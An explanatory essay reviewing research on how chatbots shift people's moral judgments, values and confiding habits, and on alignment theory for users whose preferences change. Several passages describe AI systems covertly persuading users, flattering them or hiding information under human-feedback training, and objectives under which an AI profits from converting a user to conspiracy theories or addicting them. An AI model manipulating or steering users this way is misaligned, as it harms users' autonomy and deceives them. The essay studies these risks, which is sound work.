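*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read about misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated on nine-point scales how immoral each one was and how much punishment it deserved. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgment. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's immorality rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. For comparison, each participant also had four conversations with a neutral chatbot that avoided moral questions. Participants rated the scenarios again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them rated them again about two weeks later.

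When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average immorality rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though this group included only 26 of the people who returned. Ratings of the comparison scenarios did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

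The size of the effect is uncertain. For the stricter judgments at two weeks, Teng and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of more than 2, which would be very large. Their direct comparison with the neutral chatbot, covering both directions, gives 0.41. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken right after the conversation.

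Another difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way when people are asked again, because they were extreme partly by chance. This drift might not show up in the comparison scenarios, since their average was already near the middle and movements in opposite directions could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

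Even if the effect is real, "moral values" is too strong a description of what changed. One would expect a changed value to carry over to new cases, but participants rated the same scenarios each time. Nobody knows whether someone who became more lenient about the manager would also have excused a teacher who favoured a friend's child. Participants' views on punishment also did not reliably change along with their ratings. The overall effect on those views was modest after the conversation and had disappeared two weeks later.

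### A shift in values without any persuasion

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) used chatbots that were instructed not to argue for anything. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas from Reddit that set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, someone must decide whether to take a better job in another city when their partner prefers to stay. In each of three rounds, participants wrote advice on a new dilemma, then filled in part of a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values.

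The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. Each model was instructed to act as a "thinking partner", without recommending a course of action or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. The main outcome was the average importance people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the average importance they gave to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

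Compared with the group that only read, people who talked to a model moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). All three models shifted people in roughly the same direction. People mostly gave more weight to achievement and power, and their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. By the third round, minutes later, the difference from the reading group had almost disappeared.

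Talking also took a few minutes longer than reading, so the extra time to think about the dilemma may explain some of the shift. Still, an AI can apparently affect which values a person has in mind during a decision without recommending anything. The effect would wear off by the evening, but that may not matter much for someone who accepts a job before then.

This experiment gives little support to Ammann's claim about uniformity. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in the advice participants wrote or in which values they ranked highest. By the last round, people who had talked to a model differed less from one another than the reading group did in how sharply they ranked some values above others, partly because the reading group had come to differ more. A study of one short conversation can't rule out convergence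 over years of use.

One effect probably lasted two weeks and the other only minutes because the two chatbots did different things and the researchers measured different outcomes. In Hong Kong, the chatbot argued for a verdict on a particular case, and the researchers later asked about that same case, so people could remember the arguments or just the answer they had given. Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities after a new dilemma, with different questionnaire items. They propose that the conversation brought certain values to mind, and that such influence fades as attention moves on.

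Broad values can also shift for longer when someone deliberately tries to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that was designed to make people care more about others and still had detectable effects four weeks later. Neither chatbot study combined deliberate persuasion, a general measure of values and a long follow-up.

### A month of confiding in ChatGPT

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people prefer to confide in a person or an AI. In two of their experiments, participants said which they would rather talk to about a recent emotional experience. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of their answer, to talk for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46 percent of those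 who had talked to a person. People who had wanted the AI but got a human also became more willing to choose a human.

A longer study, run with OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers analysed the 981 who met the study's requirements. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

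| Topic of conversation | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The study had no group that went without AI, but the impersonal group is a useful comparison. Daily use alone seems to have changed little, whereas personal conversation made people more willing to choose an AI. Most participants would still have chosen a human at the end. Shi and colleagues did not check whether anyone confided less in friends, or whether the change lasted beyond day 28.

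A change in belief could explain much of the change in preference in these experiments. People who talked to the AI in the five-minute experiments found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who values being understood, and discovers that a chatbot seems to understand her, can start turning to it without any change in her values. Over time, she risks having fewer of the conversations with friends that might have reminded her what a chatbot can't provide.

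In the month-long study, people whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI at the end, even after allowing for their initial preference. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that anyone trained ChatGPT to get people to confide in it. But if validation does have this effect, a company that rewarded its model for bringing users back would also be rewarding it for changing whom they confide in, which is an example of incentivised influence.

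### What changed opinions say about values

In experiments on political persuasion, AI systems changed people's opinions more than expert human persuaders did and raised more in real donations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o about British political issues remained a month later.

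Everyday chatbot use may change opinions much less than an openly persuasive conversation does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

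Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly found no evidence that the persuasive power seen in studies has an effect in the real world. Even in experiments, a convincing AI doesn't always change what people do. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but donated no differently from people who had received no advice.

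The covert result is reassuring about economic policy, but less so about subjects that people often raise with chatbots. An economic policy may seldom come up in eight weeks of ordinary use, so the chatbot may have had few chances to influence people's views on it. It would have many more chances with someone who asks every evening whether her boyfriend is treating her well.

A voter may turn against a tariff without changing her values, only because she has learned that it raises food prices. Two other studies suggest that AI persuasion often works this way. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one that tried to. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was much less effective.

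*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that argued about defence spending by appealing to pacifism or to economic conservatism. The chatbots reliably persuaded people whose values matched the appeal. But a third of conservatives hardened their position against the chatbot that argued for lower spending, and over half of liberals hardened theirs against the one that argued for higher spending. When persuasion depends on people's existing values, that is some evidence that those values aren't changing.

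So we can't conclude from the 21-point shift that one conversation can change what people care about, or from the 1-point shift that their values are safe. A person could come to care less about fairness without yet changing her mind about any policy. Eight weeks is also a short time, since the Dutch and German panels found adults' values changing over years.

### Handing over moral judgment

Studies of real conversations show what users ask AI for, but they can't compare people with and without AI. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a value judgment distorted if it isn't authentic to the user's own values. Transcripts rarely show this, so they instead counted conversations in which users hand moral judgment over to the AI, which they call "value judgment distortion potential".

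A Claude model graded each relevant conversation by how much the user deferred to the AI on questions of values. Deference was mild if the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion on such questions, moderate if they regularly treated it as the arbiter of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they were a good person, and severe if they systematically left moral judgment to it. In typical cases, the user asked the AI to judge a partner or relative, the AI called that person "toxic" or "manipulative", and the user accepted the description without much thought.

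Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues assume that a large chatbot has a hundred million conversations a day, which would mean at least 10,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgments or actions appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

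These figures count risky conversations and don't measure how many people's judgments were actually distorted. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments. However, they could confirm one only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation, and a person whose values had shifted might feel no regret. Some users may also have learned something true about a bad relationship.

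In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average for conversations with signs of actual value judgment distortion. Users' approval at the time is therefore a poor guide to what they will think once they see a problem.

A developer who trained a model directly on such ratings might also reward it for passing judgment on its users' behalf. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of human preferences, like those developers use in training, on conversations written to invite this behaviour. Selecting the responses it scored highest had little effect on the behaviour, so on this test the preference model neither encouraged it nor protected users from it.

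*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Ammann wrote with Jan Kulveit and others, describes a society-wide danger. Sharma and colleagues summarise it as follows: AI systems outcompete people in the economy and in making culture, and as people's participation becomes less necessary, they lose the ability to keep those systems in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues add that teams of people and AI assistants may displace people working alone before AI does so by itself. If people in these teams routinely leave value judgments to the AI, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be in charge of it.

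## What an AI should aim at when its user's values can change

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore her earlier request and order her a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with her diet, but the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve.

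Philosophers had already asked this about people's own choices. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered a man who once wanted above all to be a poet and no longer does, and asked whether the old ambition still gives him a reason to write poems. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of one's past, present and expected future values. This stops the present self from deciding everything, but somebody still has to set the weights. The approach is also harder to apply when an AI is involved, because the AI may affect who the person becomes. If an assistant is scored on how well it satisfies the combined values, it could raise its score by turning its user into someone who is easy to please.

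### Putting changeable wants into the model

Carroll and colleagues restate the puzzle in the mathematics that engineers use to train AI systems to act. In a Markov decision process, the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A fixed reward function represents what a person wants and scores each step. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score over H steps (the horizon).

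A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person could be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition function covers changes in the person as well as in the world. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, because current methods of learning what people want from their feedback can't reliably separate the three. A person's reward function may therefore change because they have learned a fact or eaten, even if their values have stayed the same.

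The model is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A policy *influences* the person if it changes how their reward functions are likely to develop, compared with an AI that did nothing. This definition covers side effects as well as deliberate steering. It also requires defining what doing nothing means, which is hard for a recommender system that has to show people something.

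### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob scores every exposure at −100, even those after his conversion, while converted Bob scores every exposure at +100. No policy is best by both standards, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

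One possible objective, real-time reward, scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. The first exposure costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so constant exposure over H steps scores

−100 + 100(H − 1)

This totals 0 over two steps and 100 over three. Leaving Bob alone for three steps would total only 30 if each step were worth 10, the figure Carroll and colleagues use in a parallel example. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him immediately.

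Final reward scores every step by the values Bob holds at the end. Once converted, Bob approves in retrospect of even the first exposure, so constant exposure scores 100H. Converting him is therefore the best policy, even over a single step.

Initial reward scores every step by the values Bob starts with. If he starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, which is called lock-in. If he somehow recovered, the AI would convert him again, whatever he then wanted. Asking him from time to time what he wants might not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same.

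An AI that serves someone's initial values can also change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet into Derek, whose greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy, but who does nothing about it. An AI that serves his initial values gets him writing. He turns out to hate it and scores each step at −10. The AI keeps him writing anyway, because that is what he initially wanted.

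Defenders of real-time reward might say that these scores are arbitrary, and that a Bob who really minded conversion would have scored it at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Real-time reward also adds up the scores of different selves as if they used the same scale. In another example, a person scores inaction by the AI at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. Both selves prefer inaction, but three steps of it earn only 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

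The scores may not contain the information needed to choose. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her example the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone can't get both answers from a formula that uses only that structure.

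### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, θ₀ is the person's initial cognitive state, θₜ is the state at step t, and θ_H is the final state. The sums run over all steps.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R_θₜ(step t) | The self living through each moment judges it | Converts Bob |
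| Final reward | Sum of R_θ_H(step t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob, even over one step |
| Initial reward | Sum of R_θ₀(step t) | Seems to remove any reason to change the person | Locks in a converted Bob; makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Sum of scores by the values expected without the AI | Allows for growth | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies without influence | Rules out influence | Often leaves only inaction |
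| Myopic reward | R_θₜ for the current step alone | The AI can't plan to change anyone | Keeps a converted Bob converted; favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R_θ*(step t) for one chosen θ* | Works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no reachable reward function ranks below inaction | Leaves no self worse off than inaction would | Often leaves only inaction |

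The natural shifts reward scores each step by the values the person would have had at that time without the AI. If Alice would have come to care less about her diet anyway, the assistant can relax along with her, but it gets no extra reward for persuading her to care less. However, this objective can't aim for anything better than the natural course, and some people become addicts without AI. It also doesn't rule out influence. Derek would stay ambitious without the AI, so an AI that judges by those ambitions still pushes him into poetry.

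ParetoUD is short for Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

expected score of π under R_θ ≥ expected score of inaction under R_θ, for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one of the user's selves without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so the AI may encourage either. It isn't allowed to convert Bob, because natural Bob objects.

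It may not nudge Diana either. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. This problem could get worse as AI becomes more persuasive, because the test covers every version of the user that the AI could produce, even those it never would. For example, if an assistant could turn Alice into someone who despised vegetables, it would need that hypothetical Alice's consent before helping the real Alice eat them.

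### How far ahead the AI plans

Converting Bob becomes worthwhile only from the third step, so making the AI plan less far ahead might prevent it. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports part of this idea. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, nothing happens by chance, and the AI can trigger an irreversible change from the first to the second. If the average real-time reward per step could be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change. This is because the gain continues at every later step and eventually outweighs any temporary loss from the change. Bob can recover, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the reasoning is similar.

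Short horizons don't solve the problem, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender has to optimize over a longer horizon to learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could also let a recommender find ways to addict its users.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may choose one video at a time, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining this recommender on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will come to behave like one that plans the whole session. This supports Ammann's point that the incentive to influence users can come from the company's procedure.

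In 2024, Carroll and colleagues matched common training methods to the eight objectives. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time came closest to real-time reward. Chatbot developers commonly used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward because people judge an answer after reading it, and it can encourage the model to flatter them or hide information. Training a chatbot for long conversations against a fixed model of what users want would be closer to initial reward.

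These matches are loose. The direct incentive is to win over the people comparing answers, who are often not the users. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a move towards personal assistants that remember past conversations and continually update their picture of the user. Such an assistant doesn't fit neatly into any one row of the table, and it has much more time to influence someone.

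### Limits on how much an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, which they call constructive alignment, accepts that AI will change what people want and tries to limit how. The AI pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet several constraints. One of these, bounded influence, compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention:

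Δ(t) = distance between the person's expected preferences at time t under π and under π₀

Δ(t) must never exceed a maximum, δ_max, and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay within a budget B. Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the speed of change and the second to control its total size. As written, though, the first limits how far a person can move from the baseline, however slowly they do so. The second counts a lasting change again at every step, so a small improvement that lasts for years could use up more of the budget than a brief upheaval.

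Another difficulty is that the formula compares *expected* preferences, so it can allow a small chance of a large change. In Bob's example, let 0 stand for natural Bob and 1 for converted Bob, with inaction as the baseline. A δ_max of 0.1 prevents the AI from taking an action that is certain to convert him, but if the budget is large enough, the AI may still take a 10 percent chance of converting him completely. To protect Bob, the limit would have to apply to what actually happens to him.

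Another constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that people not regret what happened when they look back at the end. Bob regrets nothing once he is converted, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward. Epistemic integrity protects him best. It forbids the AI to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape his preferences, so if the conspiracy theories are false, the AI must not lead him to believe them. This matches the ordinary explanation of why converting Bob is wrong, and it doesn't depend on how he scores anything. It wouldn't help Derek, who may have no false beliefs about poetry.

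The choice of baseline matters too. In the original example, Bob recovers if the AI leaves him alone, so keeping him converted counts as influence. A real conspiracy theorist might not recover on his own, in which case leaving him as he is would count as no influence, while helping him give up his beliefs would use up the budget. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention isn't good enough when people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor, which requires a judgment about what good influence looks like.

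### Assistants that hold people to the past

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study lock-in across a population. In their simulations, each of 1,000 people has a set of values and a personal assistant with a model of those values. The assistant updates its model gradually, so the model lags behind the person's values. People learn from their changing circumstances and from their neighbours, while each assistant pulls its user back towards the older values in its model.

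For one person and one assistant, with circumstances changing at a steady speed, the person's values end up behind by

lag = speed × (α + λ) / (λw)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its model, and w is how fast the person learns from circumstances. With the default settings for the simulations (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 times the speed of change, compared with 20 times if the assistant has no pull. Tomašev and colleagues prove that a stronger pull always makes the combined error of person and assistant worse. They connect this to Pettigrew's view, because an assistant that learns only from a person's history gives no weight to their future selves.

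But the gap between person and assistant doesn't depend on how strong the pull is. So someone who judges an assistant by how well it matches them will notice nothing wrong, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change in circumstances, people whose assistants pulled weakly recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly stayed badly adapted and kept using them. If institutions also follow what people value, the assistants slow change across society.

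Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. It assigns a best set of values to each person's circumstances and measures well-being by how close the person and the assistant are to that set, so falling behind is bad by definition. In a society that was becoming crueller, an assistant that held people to their older values might do some good, and Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. The result is more useful as a warning that an assistant with an out-of-date picture of its user could cause lock-in even without any incentive to influence anyone.

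They propose to fix this by weakening the assistant's pull, and having it update its model faster, whenever the person's values are far from what circumstances require. If Bob had been converted to the conspiracy theories but lived in a sensible society, this would make recovery easier. But if Bob didn't believe the theories and everyone around him came to, and believing them helped people get on, the same rule would help him join them. The assistant would also need to know which values the circumstances require, which brings back the problem of choosing a privileged standard.

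### Norms for the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, partly because they change and depend on context. It proposes that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

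This could explain why Bob and Diana call for different treatment. A personal trainer's job includes getting reluctant people to exercise, but no assistant's job includes turning people into conspiracy theorists. The scores leave out this information about roles. Considering the role helps less with Alice, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a good assistant would hold her to her first request, remind her of it or just order the burger. Another problem is that AI may already have influenced the values of many of the people who negotiate the standards.

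For now, developers write many of these standards themselves. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the two companies want their models to behave, both forbid manipulating users. That rule would protect Bob from an AI that deceived him, but it doesn't settle whether an AI should encourage Derek to take up poetry through honest conversation.

Rules written by one company can also make people more alike. Tomašev and colleagues found that adding values chosen by a developer to their model drew different groups towards the same point, even where people had little influence on one another. They suggest developers could instead write constitutions as families of principles that vary with context.
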